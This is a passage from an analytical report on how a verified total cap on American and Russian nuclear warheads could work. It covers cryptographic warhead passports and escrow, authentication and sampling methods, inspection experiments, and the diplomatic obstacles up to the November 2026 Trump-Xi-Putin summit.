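However, opening one entry can also reveal part of another. Perry (2025), whose *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* presents working software for the scheme, points out that a warhead that has just undergone maintenance at a site must have been at the same site in the previous entry. Such leaks are a good reason to limit the number of challenges.

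Perry's version adds a zero-knowledge proof to each update. The proof is a calculation showing that hidden data follow agreed rules, for example that a rail journey took a plausible time or that dismantlement took place at a permitted plant. Preparing a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented server, and checking it took less than a tenth of a second. The planners of the Russian database expected about one transaction a minute, so fewer than 40 such servers could prepare the proofs as fast as they were needed.

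Two of Perry's other choices suit a total cap less well. The software is meant to hide even the number of warheads until challenges reveal it, but under a cap both sides need that number at the start. It also sends each hash as soon as something happens. The delay in the 2022 proposal is safer, because a burst of hashes during a crisis could alert the other side that many warheads were moving, even if it could not tell which ones.

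The passports would also miss some warheads that a total cap might cover. A passport ends when the military gives up custody, so it would leave out retired American warheads, which Acton and colleagues want to count. The 2024 protocol by Pomper and colleagues also stops tracking warheads once missile, submarine or bomber crews receive them, because New START, then still in force, had procedures for warheads on deployed strategic systems. A total cap would now require extending the passports to both groups or listing them separately.

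### The escrow scheme of Philippe, Glaser and Felten

Sealed declarations are an older idea than digital passports. In 2003, Fetter suggested that Russia and the United States exchange complete encrypted lists and then release the keys in stages, first for the totals, then for types and sites, and later for a sample of individual warheads. Glaser and Philippe (2017) noted in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* that most states were still reluctant to make baseline declarations.

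Two years later, Philippe, Glaser and Felten worked out a version for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a full account of the country's nuclear sites before disarmament began, but that account would also have been a list of targets if the talks failed. Under their scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and disclose it site by site as the talks progressed.

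The proposal would divide a map of North Korea into a grid with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude, 151,200 in all. North Korea would record what it had at each point, or that it had nothing there. Each site record would include a random number supplied by outsiders, to prove that North Korea had not prepared the record before receiving the number. A Merkle tree would then reduce the whole grid to a single hash, short enough to write on a piece of paper. North Korea would reveal the record for each site shortly before inspectors arrived.

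This escrow is organized by location, while the passports are organized by warhead. It records the stockpile at a single moment, so in the example North Korea would agree not to move weapons between sites. Passports are better for the American and Russian stockpiles because their warheads move often. The single hash also doesn't reveal the total number of warheads, so each country would have to disclose its total separately under a cap.

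The escrow has one advantage over the passports because it also commits a country to its claims about which sites have no warheads. If the United States suspected a secret depot, it could give North Korea the coordinates and ask whether the site was in the escrow. If it was, inspectors would visit later, and if not, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection. Passports have no entries for places without warheads, so they cannot be used for this check.

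For the United States and Russia, the open list of sites in the 2024 protocol is a simpler way to get the same benefit as the escrow. Many of their storage sites are already publicly known, and neither country depends on hiding its depots to survive an attack. The escrow would be more useful to a country that depends on hidden depots.

A country could use sealed declarations without a treaty. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) describes how a state could promise to limit its missiles in silos and periodically open some empty silos to satellite view, using public random numbers to choose which ones. This works because the inside of an open silo is visible from space, but it would not work for warheads in a bunker.

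### False entries and missing warheads

A commitment stops a country from changing its records later, as long as the hash function is secure. Older functions have failed, including the once common SHA-1, under which researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash, though cryptographers had expected this for years. Because neither government trusts the other's standard function, Perry runs every record through both an American and a Russian one and joins the results, so a cheater would have to defeat both to substitute a false record.

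Joining the results does not protect secrecy equally well. If either function had a hidden flaw that made its hash reversible, someone could recover the record from that half alone. Philippe and colleagues mention more elaborate combinations that preserve each security property as long as one of the functions has it. Negotiators should prefer one of those, because a country cannot take back a hash after handing it over.

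A government can also commit to false data. If Russia entered the wrong depot in a passport before the baseline exchange, the hash would still match when Russia revealed the entry years later. The United States could detect the lie only by comparing the entry with other evidence, such as old satellite images and the dates and distances of the 500 or more shipments that Russia reported. Russia would not know everything the Americans had seen, so inventing many histories would be risky. But a plausible false entry about something no satellite had observed would probably go undetected.

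The scheme provides no direct evidence about warheads that a country doesn't declare. Moon told the officials at the 2022 demonstration that the scheme tracked only declared warheads and was not a complete verification system, and Pomper and colleagues call omitted warheads its most important risk. They argue that hiding many warheads would require a second inventory system, which would be expensive and make the warheads harder to secure. They probably overstate the difficulty of keeping a second set of records. Russia tracked its entire stockpile with paper passports and faxes until about 2000, and it could track a few hundred hidden warheads the same way.

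## Checking the count and looking for undeclared warheads

Sealed records would hold the United States and Russia to what they had declared, but inspectors would still have to compare the records with actual warheads. They would need to check whether each listed item is a real warhead, whether the number listed for each site is right, and whether any warheads are missing from the list.

Under a ceiling, a country gains by leaving warheads out of its declaration, so it usually has no reason to pass off an empty container as a warhead. Under a freeze at existing numbers, however, a country could pad its first declaration with fakes and replace them with real warheads later. A country that has to dismantle warheads could also send fakes to the plant and keep the real ones. Inspectors therefore need a test for fakes mainly at the start of a freeze and during dismantlement.

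### Telling a real warhead from a fake

In the simplest test, which is passive, inspectors place a detector near an object and count the radiation it gives off. New START inspectors used neutron detectors this way to confirm that objects the host called non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) explains that neutrons can reveal plutonium but not a weapon made only of uranium, because the relevant uranium isotopes emit far fewer neutrons. Detecting neutrons also cannot prove that an object is a warhead, since a box with some plutonium in it would give a signal too.

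A more detailed measurement could settle the matter, but it would reveal the warhead's design. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), inspectors must not learn which isotopes a warhead contains or how much of each. Governments treat this information as a military secret, and many experts argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to disclose it.

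One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the detailed measurement inside a closed box and displays only a result such as yes or no. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a system of this kind that checked for agreed characteristics of weapons-grade material. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, report that the project did not progress beyond plutonium and did not settle how the parties could trust the equipment.

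The host has to be certain that such a box does not store or transmit secrets and is safe to use near a warhead, while the inspectors have to be certain that nobody has rigged it to show "yes" every time. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) argues that measuring warheads directly would require stricter equipment checks than New START did, because the equipment would be more complex. A modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to show.

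Inspectors can also compare an object with a reference warhead, often called a template or "golden copy". The two sides might take the reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile, which is unlikely to carry a fake. The measuring device then only has to show whether the two objects match, so the sides don't have to agree on how much plutonium makes a warhead. However, each type of warhead needs its own reference.

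Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, tested a way to make this comparison without software or programmable parts. Their device fires pulses of neutrons through an object toward a detector two meters away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time gives a neutron's energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in two short periods:

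- 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, when uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, absorbs many of them;
- 95 to 105 microseconds after the pulse, when neither uranium-235 nor the common isotope uranium-238 absorbs many.

The inspectors see only the two counts, not the full spectrum, and divide the first by the second. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam so that the counts do not reveal how much uranium the object contains. The circuit has about 500 ordinary components, large enough to X-ray or take apart, and the sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them.

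In the test, highly enriched uranium represented the reference warhead and gave a ratio of 0.372, with an uncertainty of 0.008. Depleted uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238, represented the fake and gave 0.482, with an uncertainty of 0.016. The two ratios differ by six standard deviations, and a difference that large would occur by chance about once in a billion tries. Two measurements of the enriched uranium on different days agreed.

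The result is strong, but the case was easy because the objects were thin, simple pieces of metal at opposite extremes of enrichment. Kowitt and colleagues had no plutonium to test, and they did not try a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. They also left open how to check the detector, cables and neutron source.

One proposal to protect the host from doctored equipment is for the inspectors to bring several copies of the device and let the host take apart all but two. If two of ten copies were doctored, the chance that both would be left intact is 1 in 45. But a single doctored copy would have a 1 in 5 chance of being left intact, so the host would want many more than ten copies if one doctored device were enough to steal a secret.

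Inspectors may be able to confirm that a warhead has been dismantled without measuring the warhead itself. Sandia's *Confirming dismantlement of nuclear warheads while protecting sensitive information* describes a method of looking for distinctive radioactive traces in the leftover non-nuclear parts. The laboratory was planning measurements at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

### Checking the number by sampling

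To check the number at a site, inspectors can count the containers and compare the result with the declaration. Measuring what is inside every container would take too long, so they would pick some at random. If a site has N containers, D of them are false and inspectors check n, the chance of finding at least one false container is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every container in the sample is genuine. With 1,000 containers, 20 of them false, and 100 checks, it works out as

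C(980, 100) / C(1000, 100) = 900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981 ≈ 0.119

The chance of detection is therefore about 88 percent. That matches Fetter's figure for 20 checks with a tenth of the items false, because swapping D and n does not change the result.

| False containers among 1,000 | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.6% |

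Sampling is good at catching large-scale cheating but poor at catching a single false item. If the 20 false containers stayed in place, a second random sample of 100 on a later visit would raise the chance of detection to almost 99 percent.

The formula assumes that the test never makes a mistake. If it missed one false container in ten, the 88 percent chance of detection would fall to about 85 percent. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest containers, a sample of 100 would produce at least one false alarm 63 percent of the time. Negotiators would need a procedure for repeating a measurement before anyone accused the host of cheating.

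Inspectors would also have to sample containers that the host had declared empty or non-nuclear, because an extra warhead at a declared site would most likely be in one of them. For verifying a ceiling, checking these containers matters more than checking those declared to hold warheads.

### What inspectors could do at a storage site

A random sample is useful only if the host cannot move warheads before the inspectors arrive. The inspection rules in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, a UNIDIR report (Podvig 2023), show how little freedom inspectors might have. Podvig and his colleagues adapted the rules from New START and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

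The inspecting country first announces where its team will enter the host country. It names the site only after the team has arrived, and the host then has an hour to stop containers and vehicles large enough to hold a warhead from leaving the site. Tens of hours could pass between the announcement and the team's arrival at the site. A cheating host could start emptying every site within reach of the entry point as soon as it received the announcement. Under New START, Russia sometimes moved mobile missiles out of their base at that stage, which the treaty allowed. Podvig expects that satellites would probably detect a convoy carrying a whole site's warheads, but they would be less likely to detect one truck carrying two or three.

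At the site, the host gives the inspectors a diagram that separates buildings that could store warheads from auxiliary buildings. The inspectors may choose which storage buildings to enter, but the host can first cover sensitive objects while they watch the entrance from a distance. They may also ask to look closely at two auxiliary buildings. If the host refuses, they can only photograph the outside and refer the matter to a joint commission.

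The rules designed by Podvig's team let inspectors examine up to three items per visit, so 100 checks would take 34 visits. If five of a site's 50 containers were false, three random checks would find at least one only 28 percent of the time. The team designed the rules for sites that should have no warheads, where finding one would prove a violation. A total cap would require many more checks, at sites that hold real warheads.

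Inspecting real warheads brings further restrictions. Some detectors send radiation from a radioactive source or a neutron beam through a container to see whether anything inside blocks it. Podvig thought this would be safe at Menzingen-type inspections because nobody expected to find nuclear material in the containers. That reasoning does not apply to a container known to hold a warhead, so the host could reasonably insist on passive detectors or a long safety review. Inspectors would also learn where a site keeps its warheads and how it guards them, which would be useful to a thief.

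### Looking for warheads that are not on the list

Sampling cannot detect undeclared warheads, because inspectors sample only the containers at declared sites. If Russia declared 1,000 warheads and hid another 200 in a secret depot, inspectors could open all 1,000 containers and find nothing wrong. A bigger sample would make them more confident in the declared list but would not help them find the depot.

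Mayhew and colleagues distinguish between a declaration that is correct and one that is complete. IAEA inspectors learned the difference in Iraq. They had mostly checked the material and facilities Iraq declared, and in 1991 they discovered that it also had a secret weapons program.

A challenge inspection lets inspectors visit a place where the host says there are no warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits such visits, but New START and the INF Treaty did not. Governments dislike them because the suspected building may contain other military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow under a ban on all nuclear tests, so in 1963 they settled for a partial ban that they could monitor from outside each other's territory.

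A right to conduct challenge inspections is of little use unless inspectors have some idea where to look. Suppose Russia hid warheads in one of 500 suitable buildings and American inspectors could visit ten a year. Choosing at random, they would have a 2 percent chance each year of visiting the right one. With good intelligence, a single visit might be enough. Even then, Russia could move the warheads before the inspectors arrived or refuse them entry, though a refusal would raise suspicion.

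**Measurements that confirm absence.** Inspectors who enter a building have to show that its containers are not hiding a warhead. This is easier than authenticating a warhead, because if the host is honest, the measurements reveal no secrets about weapons. The two sides could agree to ignore containers below a certain size. Inspectors could look inside any others the host was willing to open and use radiation detectors on the rest.

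Lepowsky and colleagues warn that a country could get around size limits by storing its weapons partly disassembled, with the nuclear components in small containers elsewhere. In the 1980s, some Americans proposed bringing back warheads with insertable nuclear parts. Inspectors might therefore have to check small containers too.

Inspectors can also use production records to estimate how many warheads a country could have made. They add up all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium it ever produced, subtract what it used in tests, lost as waste or turned into fuel, and compare the remainder with what the country declares. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA reconstructed the history of the country's program this way, with permission to go anywhere at any time.

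South Africa's program was small, and the country wanted to prove it had nothing left. The American and Russian programs ran for decades on a much larger scale. The plutonium unaccounted for in American records from the 1990s was enough for 280 warheads, and there is little reason to expect Russian records to be better. Production records could expose a hidden stockpile of thousands but probably not one of a few hundred.

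Intelligence from satellites, intercepted messages and informants is the only way to search a whole country. It works best if hidden warheads require visible facilities. Podvig says Russia has 12 large national storage sites and about 35 smaller ones at bases, most of which have distinctive security perimeters. Troops can apparently keep warheads outside these facilities for days or perhaps weeks but must eventually return them to proper storage.

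A site that already stores warheads is one of the most convenient places for a government to hide more. It has guards, trained crews and a good reason for trucks to come and go. Measurements that confirm the absence of warheads would help to find undeclared ones, as long as inspectors could take these measurements in every building there. But a government with years to prepare could also disguise a new depot as something else, and nobody can say how likely satellites would be to find it.

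Podvig would use these methods for a more modest agreement than a total cap. Russia and the United States would move their nonstrategic warheads away from the bases where crews could load them, and inspectors would check that the base storage sites were empty. Neither side would have to declare how many warheads it had. This agreement would be much easier to verify, but it would not limit the number of warheads in central storage.

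### What happened at Menzingen

UNIDIR tested some of these methods on 8 March 2023 at a former air defense site near Menzingen, Switzerland, with the Swiss army as host. According to UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, participants from seven countries practiced the lockdown, the check of the site diagram and the visual inspections, then measured closed containers in four bunkers. The inspectors did not know which two containers held radioactive material and which two were empty.

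They used a neutron detector in two bunkers, since neutrons are a good sign of plutonium, and a gamma-ray detector, which works better for uranium, in the other two. Its built-in computer saved no data and reported only whether it had confirmed absence, detected an anomaly or reached no clear result. It also compared the signal from a separate radioactive source with and without the container in the way, to see whether the container was shielding something.

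| Contents of the container | Detector | Counts | Alarm level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californium, a strong neutron source | Neutron | 4,485 | 28 | Found |
| Nothing | Neutron | 45 | 28 | False alarm |
| About 800 grams of depleted uranium | Gamma | 1,744 | 52 | Found |
| Nothing | Gamma | 130 above background | 146 | Cleared |

Both sources were easy to find. The depleted uranium contained as much uranium-238 as 11 to 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium would. The empty containers were harder to confirm as empty. Neutrons from the californium in the bunker next door affected the measurement of one, and when Lepowsky and colleagues repeated it without the californium, they counted only 1.5. The other came close to setting off an alarm for plutonium.

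Both problems arose because nobody could move the containers, so the inspectors could not measure the background radiation in the same spot without them. Instead, they measured the neutron background outside the bunker, where it was almost ten times higher than inside, and the gamma background with the detector facing a different way. Moving the containers would have solved this, but a host might not agree to move warhead containers around a storage site for foreign inspectors.

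Background measurements also give the host a way to cheat. It could hide a radioactive source nearby during the background measurement and remove it before the inspectors measured the container. The alarm level would then be too high, and a container holding plutonium might pass.

The experiment tested the procedures fairly but was easy for the detectors. The containers provided almost no shielding, the radioactive material was not a warhead, and four measurements are too few to estimate an error rate. A real storage site would have many warheads in neighboring rooms, so leaking neutrons could be a bigger problem there.

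### Exercises before and since

Other exercises have concentrated on dismantlement. In a US-British exercise held in 2010 and 2011, participants played hosts and inspectors and found that small disturbances could easily upset confidence in the process, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. France and Germany later sponsored a series of exercises called NuDiVe at a German radiation laboratory. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes how participants removed simulated nuclear material while inspectors followed it. These exercises tested whether inspectors could track an item the host had handed over for dismantlement, but not whether they could find one it had kept back.

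The most recent work has involved less field testing. Mayhew and colleagues ran a three-day workshop in which 25 diplomats, officers and officials simulated negotiations over how to verify warheads. A partnership of more than 25 countries that studies disarmament verification met in Oslo in June 2025 and suggested exercises on transporting warheads as a next step. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of disarmament, reports that the UN General Assembly has set up a group of 21 technical experts to work on verification from 2027 to 2029, with only Russia and the United States voting against it.

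Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, propose a field experiment that would not need inspectors. A country would place barriers outside its warhead bunkers, with metal containers or reflectors that show up clearly in radar satellite images. As long as these stayed in place, outsiders could conclude that nobody had taken the warheads out. They would not learn how many were inside, so the method could support a promise to keep warheads in storage but not a cap on their number.

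### Counting what enters and leaves the warhead plants

Inspectors could learn about changes in a stockpile without entering the storage sites. Under portal monitoring, which Billingslea proposed in 2020, they watch the gates of the plants that assemble and dismantle warheads. The calculation is

present stock = starting stock + assembled − dismantled

Many warheads enter a plant for repair and come out again, so monitors would have to count all traffic in both directions. They would also need detectors to tell a warhead from other cargo. If they watched every plant and made no mistakes, they would know exactly how much the stock had changed.

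The US estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 nonstrategic warheads. If monitors watched Russia's plants for five years and counted 200 of these warheads assembled and 700 dismantled, the size of the remaining stock would still depend on how many Russia had at the start.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Assembled | +200 | +200 |
| Dismantled | −700 | −700 |
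| Stock after five years | 500 | 1,500 |

After five years of perfect monitoring, the two estimates are still 1,000 apart. The high estimate was twice the low one at the start and is now three times the low one.

At American dismantlement rates, the monitored flow could take years to match an error of that size. The United States dismantled 2,683 warheads of all kinds in fiscal years 2012 to 2023, or about 224 a year. If Russia dismantled nonstrategic warheads at that rate and made no new ones, it would need four and a half years to dismantle 1,000. At the American rate for 2023 alone, it would need more than 14 years.

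Monitoring would eventually narrow the range of estimates of Russia's nonstrategic warheads. If Russia dismantled 1,200 more of them than it assembled, it must have started with at least 1,200, and the lowest estimates would be wrong. But this method could never rule out the high estimate, which is the one that worries Washington.

The American figures also show why the calculation has to include retired warheads. The stockpile fell by 1,133 between September 2012 and September 2023, while the United States dismantled 2,375 warheads. The difference presumably came from the queue of retired warheads. In fiscal year 2022 the stockpile grew by 55, even though the United States dismantled 122 warheads. Monitors at the plant gates can track the total inventory, but they cannot see a warhead move between the military stockpile and the retired queue.

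Correcting an error in the declared starting stock requires counting the warheads directly. Slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, propose a single inspection inside each weapons storage area to confirm the declared number, followed by monitoring at the gates by people or remote sensors. The slides suggest this for deployed weapons, but a total cap would also need it at the central depots. Russia refused in 2020 even to discuss monitors outside its warhead plants before a deal, so allowing inspectors into its depots would be a large step.

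Plant monitors might also help find hidden warheads in the long run. If Russian warheads still need rebuilding every seven to fifteen years, as the 2001 estimate suggested, the hidden ones would eventually have to go back to a plant. A warhead arriving without a passport would expose the violation. Russia could avoid this by building a secret workshop, which would make hiding the warheads more expensive, or by letting them deteriorate, which would make hiding them less useful. The check would work more slowly if newer Russian warheads last longer.

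### How many hidden warheads would matter

None of these methods can prove that a country has no hidden warheads. CSIS considers complete assurance unobtainable and sets a high degree of confidence as the goal. American officials have traditionally asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. By that standard, verification can be adequate even if some cheating goes unnoticed. People disagree about how much cheating is significant, and the answer depends on how many warheads the treaty allows.

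| Permitted total for each side | 200 hidden warheads as a share of it | Hidden warheads needed to add 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 100 |
| 100 | 200% | 10 |

Under a cap of 4,000 warheads, a hidden force of 200 would change little. It would not help Russia find American submarines at sea, so the United States could still retaliate. Washington would also have a large reserve of warheads to load onto missiles and bombers if it discovered the violation. Pifer came to a similar conclusion for a ceiling of 2,500. At this level, inspectors mainly need to detect cheating involving many hundreds of warheads, and site counts, plant monitoring and intelligence together have a reasonable chance of doing that.

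A limit of 1,000 is harder to judge. The 200 hidden warheads would still not threaten submarines at sea. Hidden strategic warheads would need missiles or bombers with room for them, and a treaty could limit those missiles and bombers separately. Hidden nonstrategic warheads are more troubling because they fit on ordinary aircraft and short-range missiles that no treaty limits. The United States would also have few reserve warheads left to respond with. The current uncertainty about Russia's nonstrategic warheads would be as large as the permitted total, so a limit this low would make sense only after inspectors had counted the starting stock.

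Under a cap of 100 warheads each, a country that hid 200 more would have three times as many as its rival. If the rival kept its 100 at a few known bases, the cheater might hope to destroy nearly all of them in a surprise attack. If most were on submarines at sea, the extra warheads would be much less useful. The number of hidden warheads that would matter therefore depends partly on how well the other side can protect its own. But even a small risk of a successful first strike would be hard to accept, and no method that governments have tested can find a few dozen hidden warheads in a country the size of Russia.

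Some critics of arms control reject this kind of calculation. They argue that a government that hides even ten warheads has shown that it cannot be trusted, whatever the military effect. That is a good reason to take a proven violation seriously, but not to demand certainty before signing. The United States already faces an uncertainty of about 1,000 Russian warheads, and almost any inspection system would reduce it.

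Podvig gives a different reason for accepting imperfect checks. He says inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and the most reliable sign of cheating has been a refusal to cooperate or answer questions. Patton and Podvig add that judgments about compliance draw on everything known about a country. Outsiders can be certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships in the 1990s because its military planning and purchasing are so open. They are less sure about Russia, which made the same promise.

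This argument is convincing at high totals, where a cheater would have to deceive inspectors for years and on a large scale to gain much. It is weaker at low totals, where a careful cheater could cooperate fully at every declared site, misleading inspectors, while keeping a small number of warheads elsewhere. Because the two countries differ in openness, equal inspection rights would not give them equal confidence. Washington would probably want more inspections in Russia than Moscow would need in the United States, but a treaty would almost certainly have to give both the same number.

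## Getting Russia, China and NATO allies to agree

Since 2010, Russia has turned down every American proposal for a verified limit on all warheads, and China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal. NATO allies would not be parties to a US-Russian treaty, but those that host American nuclear bombs would probably have to let Russian inspectors onto their bases.

### What Russia has asked for in return

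Russia's oldest condition concerns missile defense. Medvedev raised it when he signed New START, and Ryabkov did so again when he first rejected the 2020 freeze. A warhead cap makes this worry more serious. If Russia expected 200 of its warheads to survive an American first strike, defenses that could stop 20 of them would hardly matter, but defenses that could stop 150 would give Russia a strong reason to build more warheads, which the cap would forbid.

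Gottemoeller wrote in her introduction to the 2022 study by Pomper and colleagues that the United States would not limit its defenses unless the talks also covered Russia's new ones, especially the S-500 system. She suggested that the two countries could reassure each other that neither would try to undermine the other's defenses, and she cited a Russian expert who thought each should let the other keep a limited defense of its homeland. Such an agreement has become harder to reach since President Trump proposed a much larger system called Golden Dome. Daryl Kimball, a longtime advocate of arms control, warned in the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) that new Pentagon interceptors would make it harder to cut offensive weapons.

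Russia also wants limits on American conventional missiles, including hypersonic gliders, that could serve the same purposes as strategic nuclear weapons. Ryabkov repeated the general point on 20 November 2026, saying it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). In 2021 the Biden administration agreed to discuss conventional missiles, but not to limit them. It wanted limits on new Russian weapons such as the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Gottemoeller thought negotiators could combine the two countries' lists, though with difficulty.

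This condition should matter less to Russia than it once did. Sokov judged that by the end of 2021 Russia and NATO had roughly equal numbers of long-range conventional weapons ready for use in Europe, with a small NATO advantage. He thought several hundred tactical nuclear warheads might be enough for their remaining missions. On current estimates, that would leave Russia with more than a thousand it could give up in negotiations. But he also expected the army's poor performance in Ukraine to make Russian officers more attached to nuclear weapons, regardless of the numerical balance.

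For years Russia has refused to negotiate on tactical weapons until the United States removes its bombs from Europe and NATO ends the arrangements under which allies would deliver them. Sokov calls this little more than a pretext. When German politicians debated returning the bombs to the United States around 2010, he writes, officials in Moscow worried that they might have to negotiate, and the Russian military was relieved when NATO kept them. Russia's freeze offer of October 2020 supports his view, because it covered tactical warheads and did not require the bombs to leave. NATO responded in 2010 that Russia should be more open about its tactical weapons and move them away from allied territory, and that further steps had to take account of Russia's larger stockpile.

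The British and French arsenals are a newer complication. When Putin suspended New START in February 2023, he said Russia would need to know how to take them into account before it discussed the treaty again. A year earlier, Sokov had expected Russia not to press this point hard, because counting British and French warheads would raise the question of counting Chinese ones, which Moscow preferred not to discuss with Beijing. Now that the United States demands China's inclusion, Russia no longer has this reason for restraint. Washington cannot trade away British or French weapons. It could allow Russia a higher ceiling to offset them or ask Britain and France to join the talks, but NATO's policy has been to keep both out of US-Russian negotiations.

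Russia's last objection is to exposing its storage sites. Sokov thinks it might accept verification on these terms:

- Inspectors would make only the checks that a particular limit required, with no extra visits to build confidence.
- They would have very limited access to storage sites and could not open shipping containers.
- No measure would let the United States follow each warhead in real time, or prevent Russia from releasing warheads to its troops in an emergency.
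- The same rules would apply at all relevant sites worldwide, including those in the United States.

Several of these terms fit methods that researchers have already designed. Warhead passports with a delay of 30 to 90 days would not allow tracking in real time, and the inspectors at Menzingen measured containers without opening them. A total cap would also avoid the need to define a nonstrategic warhead and to distinguish one from a strategic warhead in storage, two problems that Sokov foresees in a treaty on tactical weapons alone. The serious conflict is over access, because inspectors would have to visit the depots repeatedly to count the starting stock. Sokov also expects Russia to demand inspections of American ships and submarines, which the US Navy has traditionally rejected.

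Sokov suggests beginning with checks that hardly affect military operations and adding stricter ones after a few years, as happened when the Pentagon paid for security at Russian depots. The United States would open some sites on its own territory from the start. NATO could also offer inspections in its eastern member states, to show that it had kept to its 1997 statement that it had no intention of deploying nuclear weapons there. Sokov doubts that the Russian military would discuss any of this unless Putin ordered it to.

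Russia has a good reason to prefer a total cap to a narrower agreement. Gottemoeller says Russia will not consider limits on its tactical warheads unless the United States limits the warheads it could upload. Sokov adds that Russia will not accept equal ceilings on tactical warheads alone, because its military believes it needs more of them than NATO has. A single total would limit the American reserve and let Russia keep its lead in tactical weapons. In 2010 the Senate demanded talks on tactical weapons only, which offered Russia neither benefit.

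### From the Geneva dialogue to the end of New START

President Biden adopted the goal of limiting all warheads soon after he extended New START. He and Putin met in Geneva in June 2021 and launched a dialogue on strategic stability, partly to start work on the treaty's successor. American officials insisted that the successor cover all nuclear weapons and limit the warheads themselves. Gottemoeller reports that some Russian experts were again saying that Moscow supported the 2020 freeze, as a first step toward verified limits once the two sides had agreed on monitoring.

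That was close to what the United States had wanted in 2020, but the experts did not speak for the government. The two delegations met only three times before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Washington broke off the dialogue, which was too few to show whether Russia would have accepted monitoring.

In June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, publicly offered to discuss a framework to follow New START without waiting for the United States and Russia to settle their other disputes. Foreign Minister Lavrov rejected the offer in January 2024, arguing that Russia could not discuss arms control separately from Western policy on Ukraine. A more modest American proposal would probably have failed too, because he objected to the state of relations rather than to particular terms.

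Putin's offer of 22 September 2025 was much narrower than the Russian offer of 2020. He proposed that for a year both countries informally observe New START's central limits, which don't cover stored or tactical warheads. Trump called the proposal a "good idea", but Liang reports that on 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, Russia was still waiting for a formal reply. Trump and Putin had planned to discuss arms control at a summit in August 2025, but the meeting ended before they got to it. According to Axios, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi also discussed observing the limits for six months. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed this, but American officials did not.

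On 11 February Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the expired treaty's limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. Neither country could send inspectors to check the other's compliance.

### The American search for a three-way deal

DiNanno presented the new American position in Geneva on 6 February, in a speech that appears in the U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026* (2026). He called for "taking into account all Russian nuclear weapons" and addressing the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile. He named no ceiling, did not offer to count every American warhead, and listed the American reserve among the means of strengthening deterrence. Russia had little reason to respond to a proposal that would count its whole arsenal but included no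 limit on the American reserve.

The administration was also unclear about who should take part. In January Trump had told *The New York Times* that including China would be appropriate but that "I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese." In February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States had proposed multilateral talks. In April he said it had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, a list that did not include limits on warheads. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that diplomats could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal.

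Trump raised the subject with Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reported that he wanted a pact to cap the warheads in each country's arsenal. That would be a total cap, but the published reports give no figure and do not say whether it would include retired warheads. Trump said he had received "a very positive response" but that nobody had committed to anything. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

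When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House said that Trump had advocated three-way negotiations, but the Chinese account again left this out. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) noted that the White House had not said which weapons the talks would cover or when they would begin.

Russia showed little interest. In June Ryabkov acknowledged signals that Washington might discuss some aspects of strategic stability, possibly with Russia alone. He said a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy toward Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026)). In August a source told the newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on arms control and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)).

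Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, the first such summit of the three countries' leaders. In a joint declaration, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration set no limits or timetable. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin admitted that the declaration was not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply. Wang said the three governments would continue to coordinate at working level.

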